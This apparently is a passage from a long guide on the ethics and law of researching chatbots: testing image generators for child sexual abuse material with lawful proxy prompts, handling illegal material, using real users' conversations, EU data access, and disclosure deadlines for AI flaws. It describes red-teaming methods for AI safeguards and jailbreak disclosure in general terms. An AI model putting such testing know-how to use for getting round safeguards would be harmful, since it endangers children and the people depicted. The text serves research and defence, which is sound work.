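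The objection is that companies and their chosen partners would then be checking themselves. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's call for reform but doubts that xAI is very interested in making Grok safer. A safe harbour lets a company test but doesn't make it do so, and Section 111 doesn't require anyone to test either. A campaigner quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* wanted developers to be required to use the new provision.

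Outsiders also learn little from the tests companies already run. Meta and Microsoft committed in 2024 to safety principles that include testing for AI-generated abuse material, and Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts run such tests. But companies rarely discuss these tests in public. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that its researchers could not get an interview with any firm that sells AI testing services.

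Very few people should be allowed to generate these images, but companies should not choose those people or keep their results secret. The British model handles the choice better than Pfefferkorn's because a minister picks the testers. The regulations should also require authorised testers to publish, for each product, how many requests they sent and how many succeeded. The public could then compare companies without the testers revealing any images or prompts.

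### What other researchers can lawfully test

A researcher without authorisation can still learn a good deal by using only prompts that could not produce an illegal answer. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, likewise asks testers to keep their tests realistic while staying within the law.

A chatbot that can't make pictures is safer to test, but some text is illegal too. In England, possessing guidance on sexually abusing children is a crime, so a tester shouldn't ask for any. It is better to pose as a 15-year-old whose classmate is threatening to make a fake nude picture of her, and record whether the chatbot tells her where to get help. The tester can also ask a chatbot what it would refuse, though its answer is weak evidence of what it would actually do.

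Researchers can test some safeguards with harmless requests that resemble the prohibited ones. To test whether an image generator recognises children, a researcher could upload generated portraits of fully clothed people who look 12, 16 and 30, and ask for a beer advertisement featuring each one. If the product shows the 12-year-old holding a beer, it is bad at recognising children or doesn't act on what it recognises. It might still have a stricter filter for sexual requests, so the result would suggest, but not prove, that it would fail to block sexual images of children.

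**How models combine ideas.** Thorn suggests that a model able to depict children and naked adults separately can also combine them. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and her colleagues are studying this with harmless substitutes. After they filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. The results are preliminary and come from models whose training the researchers control, so they don't show what a commercial product would let through. But they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on cleaning its training data.

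Outsiders can use lawful pictures, such as medical drawings, to measure how often a filter blocks things it shouldn't. To measure how much abuse material it misses, someone has to run it on real examples. Thorn sends its models to partners who are legally allowed to store such material and waits for their results, which slows its work but keeps the images away from its engineers.

Researchers can study how common AI-generated child sexual abuse material is without making any. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) says its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The charity is one of the few organisations licensed to search for such material, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025). The foundation's count is a minimum, since analysts can assess only what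 they find.

### When illegal material turns up

A researcher may come across abuse images without looking for them, for example while collecting sexual images of adults. The safest response is to stop and leave the remaining files unopened. The researcher should not take a screenshot or ask a colleague for a second opinion, because each copy may be another offence.

They should then write down where the material is and report that location to a hotline. The hotline is the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. AI Forensics referred suspected images of minors in this way. Reporting the location is better than emailing the file, which could count as distribution. If the file is already on the researcher's computer, they should call a lawyer or the police at once, because keeping it may be a crime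 and deleting it may destroy evidence.

Federal law has a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three such images, promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, and let nobody else see them. It can protect someone who found an image by accident, but not someone who set out to produce one.

American online companies must report apparent abuse material they discover. Ordinary users generally have no federal duty to do so, though some states and universities require staff to report suspected abuse. In England, the Crime and Policing Act will require adults in certain roles with children to report suspected sexual offences, including those they learn of by seeing an image. That duty had not come into force by late August 2026. It would not normally cover someone who only tests a chatbot, but it might cover a teacher who runs a study with pupils.

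Companies are also likely to report testers. Pfefferkorn predicted in 2024 that platforms would report all AI-generated abuse material, including images that the First Amendment protects. OpenAI's blueprint recommends that reports include the user's account details, the prompt and any repeated attempts. An investigator would see what the researcher typed but not the reason for it. A dated research plan and a lawyer's advice would help explain that reason, but neither is a defence.

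### The strain on people who view it

This work may harm the people who do it lawfully. According to the British factsheet, 65% of the AI-generated abuse videos that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025 fell into the most severe category, which includes penetration and sadism. Watching such a video may be distressing even for someone who knows it is AI-generated, particularly if the child in it is real.

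The British government planned a group of experts to help design safe testing. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the group's tasks would include preventing leaks and supporting researchers emotionally affected by the work. The need for emotional support is another practical argument for authorised bodies, because a hotline, unlike a doctoral student working alone, can employ counsellors.

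Teams that study lawful sexual images need protection too, since they may come across something worse. Software can sort the files first, so that people look only at those that need human judgement. Viewing them small, blurred and without sound should make the work easier to bear. Supervisors should limit the hours, arrange counselling before anyone asks for it, and make sure nobody loses pay by leaving the project. A supervisor who can't offer this should choose a test that produces nothing to look at.

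## Conversations and posts of real users

Researchers who write their own prompts, as the Reuters reporters did, learn how a product responds but not what people ask it for. To learn that, they have to read what real users wrote, and most of those users never expected a researcher to read it.

Real users also make requests that testers might not think of. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, three researchers at Delft University of Technology examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. In 1,526 of them, about 3%, a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one. In 28% of these cases the user wanted a particular costume and typically attached a picture of it for Grok to put on the person, so the words alone could look harmless. The conversations also showed, as no set of test prompts could have, that a few people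 were responsible for much of the abuse, with 170 users who asked more than once accounting for 56% of the cases.

### Public, reachable and knowingly shared

Material is reachable if a stranger can open it without breaking into anything. It is public if the person who posted it meant it for anyone who came across it. It is knowingly shared if the person understood who would see it and how they would use it.

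Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, creates a link to the conversation and sends it to her sister. If a web archive saves the page, anyone can reach the conversation, even though she knowingly shared it only with her sister. If she instead posts it on an open X account, she has made it public, but she still hasn't agreed to a stranger copying it into a dataset that may outlast her account.

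A script collects all of this in the same way, so researchers can easily slip into treating whatever they can download as public.

### Four sources of conversations

Consent is clearest when people agree before they type anything. WildChat, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, consists of conversations with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), users got free access in exchange for agreeing twice to the collection and publication of what they wrote. Some typed in sensitive personal details anyway. The dataset has since grown to about 4.7 million conversations, and researchers still use it, for example in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

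People who know that others will read their conversations may hold back, and people who come for free access are not typical of ChatGPT's users. WildChat reached OpenAI's models through the API, so it also doesn't show how the ChatGPT website behaves.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users, who requested their histories and donated 138,000 past conversations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them. Half of the users lived in the United States, where the GDPR normally gives them no such right, but ChatGPT lets any user export their history. The researchers explained the risks, did not collect the file of names and contact details, and promised to delete everything within three years of the project's end.

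Most of these conversations took place before the participants had heard of the study, so they show natural behaviour, and the participants did consent to sharing them. That consent was broad, however. Participants received $5 for their conversations and donated about 460 each on average, often covering years, so few can have reread them all. Health was the most common topic. Researchers using this method should let people search their histories and remove conversations before handing them over.

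People who post on an open platform have not agreed to any research, but they at least know that strangers can read their posts. *@GrokSet* (2026) collects 182,707 public threads with Grok from X and replaces users' names with numbered tokens. It keeps the posts' wording, so anyone could probably find the author of a post that is still online by searching for its text.

Consent is weakest for conversations collected through shared links. ChatGPT lets users create a link to a conversation, and the Internet Archive has saved copies of many of these conversations. For *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for*, published in the Washington Post in November 2025, De Vynck and Merrill downloaded 93,268 archived conversations and analysed the 47,000 that were mainly in English. These contained more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers. One user, asking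 for help with a police report about a husband who had threatened their life, gave their own name, their address and their children's names.

De Vynck and Merrill acknowledge that many of these people may not have realised that their conversations would be preserved in public. In July 2025 OpenAI had removed an option that let Google find shared conversations, saying that people had made some public by accident, but the archived copies remained. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Internet Archive said that it would probably exclude them if OpenAI asked, but that OpenAI had not done so. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* described archived conversations from several companies' chatbots.

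*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) went further than the newspaper and released 142,808 such conversations as a dataset. An ethics board had approved the collection, and the researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details. They describe the links as ones that users "chose to share publicly", but someone who clicks a button to show a colleague a conversation hasn't decided to publish it. They also count it as an advantage that the users didn't know anyone was watching, since people then behave more naturally, but this also means nobody can say the users consented.

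The Washington Post had used WildChat for a similar story in 2024 (Willison, 2024, *What do people really ask chatbots?*). Switching to shared links gave it evidence about ChatGPT itself, but without the users' consent. This is defensible for a newspaper that publishes mostly counts, because otherwise OpenAI alone decides what the public learns about how people use ChatGPT. Releasing the conversations themselves is harder to defend, because a user who later deletes the link can't delete the copies.

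None of these sources includes consent from the people users write about. One man in the Post's collection gave ChatGPT names and locations while seeking help with a letter asking his ex-wife to let him see their children. Even if he had signed a consent form, it could not have covered his family.

### AI Forensics and the Grok images

AI Forensics studied real users' posts at the height of the Grok scandal. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok's X account and 20,000 images that Grok had generated, all from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without selecting for any kind of content.

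AI models did most of the sorting. A model from the French company Mistral read the posts, at least a quarter of which were requests for images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognisable public figure.

Of the 20,000 images, 94% showed a person and 53% showed someone in minimal attire. Of the people in minimal attire, 81% appeared to be women. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Somebody who looked 18 or younger appeared in 2% of the images. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of the 20,000 images contained Nazi symbols or propaganda for the Islamic State group.

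The posts also showed that the people in the pictures had little say. About 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of these replies, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post.

Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and reports that this confirmed the shares for minimal attire and for women. A check of that size can confirm that roughly half the images showed minimal attire, give or take ten percentage points. It provides almost no evidence about children, because only about two images in a hundred would show anyone who looked 18 or younger. Reviewing all the flagged images removed false alarms but couldn't reveal any children whom Gemini had missed.

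AI Forensics was less careful in its follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images. It also reports that by 13 and 14 January the share of images with minimal attire had fallen below 10%, which suggests that X had added some safeguards. But X had also restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, so part of the fall may reflect a change in who was requesting images.

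#### Sending the images to Google

Sending the images to Google was the most questionable choice. Many of the people in them had already lost control of their pictures, and this gave another company copies. Nobody had filtered the images first, so the upload included the 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire, which was legally risky as well as unkind.

The Delft researchers ran an open model on their own computers, so no outside company received any data. Karnam and colleagues used an OpenAI model to label ChatGPT conversations, reasoning that OpenAI already had them. They also chose a type of account whose data OpenAI does not use to improve its models. The New York Times's description of its method links to OpenAI's moderation service, so the newspaper apparently sent images to an outside company too.

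AI Forensics can argue that the images were already public on X and that speed mattered. It published on 5 January, three days after collecting the posts, while the abuse was still going on. A small organisation also may not own computers that can run a large model. This is a fair defence in an emergency, but a small model on the group's own machines could have set aside pictures that might show children before the rest went to Google.

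#### Guessing gender from profiles

Bouchaud also ran face-analysis software on the requesters' profile pictures to find out who was asking for the images. 30% of the pictures contained a face, and the software classed 83% of those faces as male. First names appeared in 27% of usernames, and 84% of those names were typically male.

*Grok Unleashed* acknowledges the weaknesses of this method, which treats gender as binary and assumes that a profile picture shows its owner. The follow-up omits these caveats and reports that 83% of requesters appeared male. That figure covers everyone who asked for an image of any kind and whose profile showed a face, though readers could easily take it to describe men who sexualised women. The names gave almost the same result as the pictures, so the study could have left out the face analysis with little loss.

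#### Quoting, withholding and referring

*Grok Unleashed* quotes several prompts word for word. Five come from replies to a single post, apparently by a teenage girl who had asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself. The quotations show how crude the requests were and how little skill they took. But AI Forensics reported that most of the content was still online, so a reader could have searched X for the wording and found the girl. Reworded prompts from several threads would have made the same point.

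AI Forensics was right to withhold the pictures Grok made in response. For the follow-up, it examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and reported suspected images of minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French hotline with official status under EU law. Bouchaud had also reviewed about 800 archived links to images and videos from Grok's own service, according to *Wired*'s *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*. The people who made these may have thought nobody else would see them. Their claim to privacy is weak if they made sexual images of real people without consent, but a researcher who opens the links has to protect the people depicted, who have a strong claim to privacy.

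The Delft researchers published no images or raw conversations, but they included a chart naming the celebrities whom users sexualised most often, to show that the abuse crosses borders. A list of countries and professions would have shown this without naming anyone.

### Three counts of the same images

Two other organisations counted Grok's images in January 2026. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample from 4.6 million images and used AI to help classify it. The New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters then reviewed a selection by hand.

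| | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |

The shares differ mainly because the three counted different things. The Center's estimate for women alone was almost two million images over 11 days, according to The Independent. That is close to the newspaper's estimate of 1.8 million over nine days.

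The Center's random sample is the best basis for estimating a total. The newspaper didn't explain in its article how it chose its 525,000 images, and even a very large sample can be skewed. With 20,000 random images, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point, so labelling mistakes matter far more. Automated labels can be badly wrong. A human reviewer at Delft rejected 1,117 (42%) of the 2,643 conversations that the model had flagged. The Delft model had a harder task, since it had to judge the request as well as the picture, but the rejections still show that human checks are worthwhile.

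Estimates for rare categories are much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, so the sample doesn't support a claim of "more than 20,000".

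Sample size also affects the people in the pictures. The Center could have copied a tenth as many images, a random sample of 2,000, and still estimated its main figure to within about two percentage points. But it would probably have found only about ten images of children, which is a good reason for the larger sample. Researchers should decide how precise an answer they need before deciding how many strangers' pictures to collect.

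### When researchers can't ask everyone

On Character.AI, users design chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.8 million characters by about 338,000 creators. They closely analysed 2,468 of the descriptions, along with 2,078 Reddit posts. New York University's review board exempted the study from full review. The researchers could not ask everyone for consent, and they reasoned that in such cases they should follow the best practice of earlier social-media research and make the writers hard to identify.

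The researchers reworded every Reddit quotation so that nobody could find the original by searching, and they did not name the forums. One forum was a small community of people who felt addicted to chatbots, so the researchers combined its posts with posts about addiction from elsewhere. They also removed "unlisted" characters from the dataset they plan to share with other researchers on request. These characters were reachable but did not appear in the site's search, and their creators had chosen not to make them public.

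Kieserman and colleagues quoted public characters word for word. That seems reasonable for a character that has had millions of conversations, but one of those quoted had only 21 interactions. Its creator may never have thought about an audience, since Character.AI makes characters public unless the creator changes the setting. The study also cites the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research, though the researchers were not looking for a security flaw.

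Researchers can also be too quick to argue that consent is impractical. They cannot ask 338,000 people, but they can often ask the dozen they plan to quote. Privacy measures sometimes prevent this. Reddit's research tool removes usernames, which protects the posters but also stops researchers from contacting them.

### How a quotation can identify someone

Re-identification means working out who somebody is from data that don't name them. Suppose a study quotes an anonymous user: "I told my bot I'd failed the midwifery exam again before I told my wife." A reader pastes the sentence into a search engine and finds the original post, which shows the username. Under the same username, the man has asked about parking at a particular hospital and posted a photograph of his dog. A colleague who recognises the dog now knows that he failed the exam again and told a chatbot before he told his wife.

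Paraphrasing a post makes it harder to trace. The researcher could write that one trainee told a chatbot about his bad exam results before telling his family, then search for the new sentence to make sure it doesn't lead back to the post. Some search tools match meaning as well as exact words, so leaving out that he was studying midwifery protects him better than rearranging the sentence. The researcher could also tell readers that the quotations are reworded. Readers can't check a paraphrase against the original, but an editor or reviewer could do so in confidence.

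Aggregation means reporting totals for a group instead of individual cases. A statement that 40 of 800 posts mentioned exams identifies nobody. Small numbers can still identify someone, as when a table lists one trainee midwife in a small town and his colleagues recognize him. Researchers should merge such groups or leave them out.

Deleting the data limits how long it can cause harm, but it also makes the study harder for others to check. Setting a fixed deletion date, as Karnam and colleagues did, leaves time for challenges. Once researchers have released a dataset for anyone to download, they can no longer ensure that every copy is deleted. Reddit's research tool leaves out posts that users have deleted, but a copy on a researcher's computer may still contain them, so the researcher should check shortly before publication that any quoted post still exists.

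### What European data-protection law allows

The GDPR protects personal data even when they are public. It still applies after names are replaced with codes if the researcher can link the codes to people. It does not always require consent. A public university can often rely instead on its task of doing research in the public interest, and a campaign group can rely on its legitimate interests if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh them.

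Researchers also get several concessions:

- **Reuse:** they may use data that someone originally collected for another purpose.
- **Storage:** they may keep data for longer than other users could.
- **Notice:** they need not inform every person individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, though they must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice.
- **Erasure:** they may refuse a request to delete data if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously damage it.

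In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must collect no more data than they need, use codes instead of names where the work allows it, and use anonymous data if that would be enough. A researcher who wants an outside company to label the data normally needs a contract that limits what the company may do with it.

Stricter rules apply to information about health, sex life, religion and politics, which people often discuss with chatbots. One exception covers information that a person has "manifestly made public". It would probably cover someone's post about their own illness on an open X account, but it is unlikely to cover a link to a chat sent to a sister. It can't cover what a user writes about someone else's illness. A separate exception for research depends on EU or national law, so a study that is lawful in one member state may need a different justification in another.

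Member states must also make exemptions for journalism where needed to protect free expression. A newspaper may therefore be able to publish something that a university could not.

### The right to collect public data

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that are already public on the platform, for studies of systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or gender-based violence. Data-protection law governs how researchers treat people's data but doesn't require platforms to provide it. To qualify, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They don't have to belong to a university, so campaign groups can qualify.

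X has been slow to honour this right. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes how the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked X for data in June 2025 to study the promotion of apps that undress people. X refused, saying the group had not shown a link to the specified "systemic risks in the EU", and rejected many other applications in the same words. AlgorithmWatch complained and got no answer. Apple and Google gave it access to data from their app stores fairly easily, while Meta's official tool came with burdensome rules.

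On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision against a company for breaking the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to X's application procedure for researchers and to its terms of service, which forbid independent collection of public data. X had 90 working days to fix these problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the fine also covered misleading blue checkmarks and a poor archive of advertisements.

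The fine is politically contested. In January 2026 Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasoning and called it a "secret censorship decision" (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). Two days earlier the Commission had opened a further investigation into whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

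The Delft researchers had also asked X for access in late 2025, and X had refused. They then used ten accounts created for the purpose to collect posts from Grok's public page, and finished before X's 90 days were up. They admit that this probably broke X's rules. They used ten accounts because X might have slowed or blocked a single one, which amounts to circumventing a limit. But they had asked for access first, kept to about 3,000 requests a day and collected only what any visitor to the page could see. The Commission had already found that X's ban on such collection was part of its breach of the Act, so that clause deserves much less respect than an ordinary contract term.

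A right of access against X does not mean that the people who post there have consented, so the Delft researchers still had to protect them. They removed usernames before storing any data and did not share the data with anyone.

The right also covers only part of what researchers want to study. AI Forensics pointed out in January 2026 that the Digital Services Act applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's own website and app, where users could make far more explicit images. Conversations there are not public, so Article 40(12) would be of little use even if the Act applied. For private chatbot conversations, the most useful European right belongs to the users, who can request their own histories and decide whether to give them to a researcher.

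## How long to wait before publishing

Researchers must decide whether to publish a result immediately or tell the developer first and wait. Security researchers faced this choice long before chatbots existed, and AI companies have borrowed many of their rules. Those rules work better for software flaws than for chatbots that give bad advice.

### Report, fix, publish

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher describes a vulnerability to the developer in private, the developer fixes it, and the researcher then publishes. The delay before publication, called an embargo, is meant to keep attackers from learning of the flaw before users have the fix.

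A developer who decides when a flaw is published has little reason to fix it quickly. Google's security researchers let developers choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while others never came, according to Project Zero (2019). Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, instead gives developers 90 days, then publishes the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed. By July 2025 it had applied this deadline to 2,131 flaws, and developers had fixed 95.5% of them in time. Software companies may also have become faster for other reasons, but the difference from the earlier years is large.

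The 90-day deadline is a compromise. Developers need time to write, test and distribute a fix, but attackers often find the same flaws independently, so a long silence protects users less than it seems to. Project Zero accepts that it will sometimes publish unfixed flaws. It says this helps attackers little, because it usually describes only one part of an attack and completing it takes skilled work.

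Language models have made that work much easier. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now find flaws faster and work out what was wrong from a published fix almost at once. In November 2026, Project Zero stopped withholding details for 30 days after a fix, and it is also shortening its deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for shortening the period Anthropic allows when it finds flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no period.

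| Who found the flaw | Time before publication | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | Now |
| Project Zero | 60 days | From 2 February 2027 |
| Project Zero | 30 days | From 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | Reports made before 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Reports made from 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | No fixed period | Since September 2025 |

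Even a short embargo can fail. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days. Others had found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

Software companies told Project Zero that abruptly shortening the waiting period would also do harm. They might fix flaws with a deadline before more serious ones without one, and companies that couldn't keep up might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore reducing the period in stages. Even so, an AI company that wants 90 days to deal with a chatbot's bad answers is asking for more time than many software makers will soon get to fix a dangerous flaw.

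### The case for telling the developer first

Notifying the developer before publishing makes sense if the developer can fix the problem, silence keeps the problem from people who would exploit it, users lose little by waiting, and the researcher trusts the developer to use the time well. These conditions often hold for a vulnerability, but several may not hold for a behavioural finding.

Programmers can usually repair a software vulnerability by changing particular lines of code, and then check that the attack no longer works. But a chatbot that gives a dangerous painkiller dose in 30 of 200 answers has no faulty line to change. Its developer can retrain the model, add a filter or rewrite the hidden instructions, which might reduce the rate from 15% to 5%. There is no agreement on whether that counts as fixed, so an embargo that lasts until the problem is fixed could continue indefinitely.

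Companies and researchers disagree about how hard such repairs are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote Google as saying that dealing with jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That is plausible for requests a filter can recognise, such as questions about building a weapon, but less so for a wrong number in an otherwise sensible answer about painkillers.

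Project Zero has had the same difficulty with ordinary software. It often had to exchange several messages with a developer before they agreed whether a flaw was fixed. Under its new policy, it publishes on the set day whether or not the flaw is fixed. If a developer says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details at once and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. If a developer marks a researcher's report about bad medical advice "out of scope", the researcher could fairly also publish at once.

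Secrecy also achieves little when a plain request produces an answer that mainly endangers the person who asks. The argument for silence is much stronger if the product harms other people and few have noticed. Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws doesn't apply in that case, because copying a plain request takes no skill.

Waiting to publish does users little harm if attackers don't yet know about the flaw and users could do nothing about it anyway. It does more harm when a chatbot gives bad advice about medicine doses, because the advice is already reaching people, and they could check the dose on the packet if somebody warned them.

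A warning can also come too late to be useful. In 2023 two campaign groups tested Microsoft's Bing Chat on upcoming elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. According to AlgorithmWatch, on 12 September the chatbot put the Bavarian party Freie Wähler at 4% in the polls, while that day's forecasts ranged from 12% to 17%. The groups had published their first results by 5 October (The Decoder, *Microsoft unable or unwilling to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues, says AlgorithmWatch*, 2023). Bavaria and Hesse voted three days later, and Switzerland on 22 October. Delaying those results by another 30 days would have kept the warning from voters in all three elections.

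Trusting the developer is harder with a chatbot than with installed software. Old versions of a program stay on people's computers, so a researcher can still show that the flaw existed. The company that runs a chatbot can change it overnight and then truthfully say that it can't reproduce the result. New users are safer after such a change, and many companies would make it in good faith. But people who have already taken the wrong dose would not find out, and the public would not learn how long the problem lasted.

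To protect the evidence, researchers should make dated screen recordings and ask someone outside the team to repeat part of the test before they tell the company. They should also withhold some of the test questions. If the chatbot later answers the disclosed questions well and the withheld ones badly, the company has probably corrected only the answers it was shown.

The best argument for notifying a developer before publication is that the developer may spot an error the researcher missed, rather than that it can make repairs. Before later German state elections, AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots again, this time through the API. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, Google replied that people normally use Gemini through its app or website, where Google could not reproduce the answers and where Gemini blocked questions about elections as intended.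 Google had an obvious interest in saying this, but it had identified a real limit of the test that readers needed to know about. A company needs a few days rather than three months to make such a point.

### A simple comparison

The inequality below sets out the trade-off. It is an illustration, not an established formula, and the numbers in both examples are invented. Publishing at once does better than waiting *T* days when

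**T(wh − m) + (q − p)L > 0**

- **h** is the number of people harmed each day if nobody warns them.
- **w** is the share of that harm that a warning prevents.
- **m** is the number of extra people harmed each day because publicity attracts abusers.
- **q** is the chance of a fix if the researcher publishes at once, and **p** is the chance if the researcher waits.
- **L** is the number of people harmed in the long run if the developer never fixes the problem.

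During the waiting period, publishing at once saves *wh* people and harms *m* others each day, so the net benefit over *T* days is *T(wh − m)*. If publishing at once also makes a fix more likely, it prevents a share of the harm after that period. That share equals the chance of a fix with immediate publication minus the chance of a fix with waiting.

Publishing at once would prevent more harm than waiting in the following hypothetical case. A popular chatbot recommends dangerous doses of painkillers, and 10 people a day are harmed. A public warning would prevent a fifth of these cases, or two a day. Abusers have no use for the finding, so *m* is zero. If waiting doesn't change the chance of a fix, a 30-day delay would leave 60 people harmed whom a warning would have protected.

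That answer could change if waiting affects the chance of a fix. Suppose the problem would harm 2,000 people in the long run if it weren't fixed. Waiting would be better if it raised the chance of a fix by more than three percentage points, because 3% of 2,000 is 60. A researcher who waits still publishes eventually, so the company faces publicity either way and the chance of a fix may be similar. But even a small difference can matter more than what happens during the embargo.

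**A case for waiting.** A little-known photo app turns pictures of clothed people into nude ones for anyone who asks, and harms five people a day. A public warning would prevent only 2% of this harm, or 0.1 cases a day, because most victims have never used the app and can't stop others from uploading their pictures. Publicity would also attract new abusers, who would harm 12 more people a day. It would raise the chance of a fix from 60% to 70%, and a fix would spare 1,000 people in the long run. The net benefit of publishing now instead of waiting 30 days is 30 × (0.1 − 12) + 0.1 × 1,000 = −257 people spared harm, so the researcher should wait.

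If the app were already notorious, another article might add only two victims a day. The result would be 30 × (0.1 − 2) + 100, or 43, and publishing at once would be better. Researchers were in roughly this position with Grok in January 2026, when anyone on X could already see what it did.

If waiting doesn't affect the chance of a fix, the length of the wait changes how much is at stake but not whether publishing now or waiting is better. On that assumption, a researcher who thinks a warning would save more people each day than publicity would harm has no reason to wait even a week.

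The comparison assumes that no fix arrives during the embargo and that nobody else publishes the finding first. It ignores the chance that the finding is wrong or that the evidence disappears. It also adds together people with different claims, such as someone who chose to ask a chatbot for advice and a stranger in an uploaded photograph. Researchers rarely know any of these numbers, but they can make rough guesses and see which guess would have to be wrong to reverse the decision.

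### Where researchers can report a finding

A researcher who decides to give notice may struggle to find anyone to notify. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many AI researchers they consulted did not know about the existing options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

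OpenAI's main programme for safety problems excludes most behavioural findings. The programme, described in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026), offers rewards for problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks and "general content-policy bypasses" that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A chatbot that gives a dangerous dose in 15% of its answers meets the first condition but probably not the second, so it is hard to report through this programme because it is hard to fix. OpenAI has a separate form for reporting content, but the survey by Longpre and colleagues does not list coordination with other organisations or public disclosure for it.

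Anthropic excludes harmful content, jailbreaks and false statements from its bug bounty and asks people to report them by email to a separate address. Its July 2026 transparency page gives a different address for safety issues and jailbreaks, so an outsider can reasonably write to both.

In its bug bounty rules, Anthropic says that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell anyone else that a vulnerability exists until it has confirmed in writing, and it sets no deadline for doing so. The rules refer to vulnerabilities and exclude model content, so someone who emails Anthropic about bad medical advice has arguably not accepted this condition. Researchers should decide whether it applies to them before they send anything. They can state the publication date in the first message and say that they are giving notice, not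 asking for permission.

Anthropic and OpenAI both claim more freedom for themselves when they find flaws in other developers' software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic plans to publish at the deadline and aims to bring in an outside coordinator if the developer hasn't answered within 15 days. OpenAI may publish without the developer's consent if the developer is unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect users or the public interest. Both companies would find it hard to call outside researchers irresponsible for adopting either policy almost unchanged.

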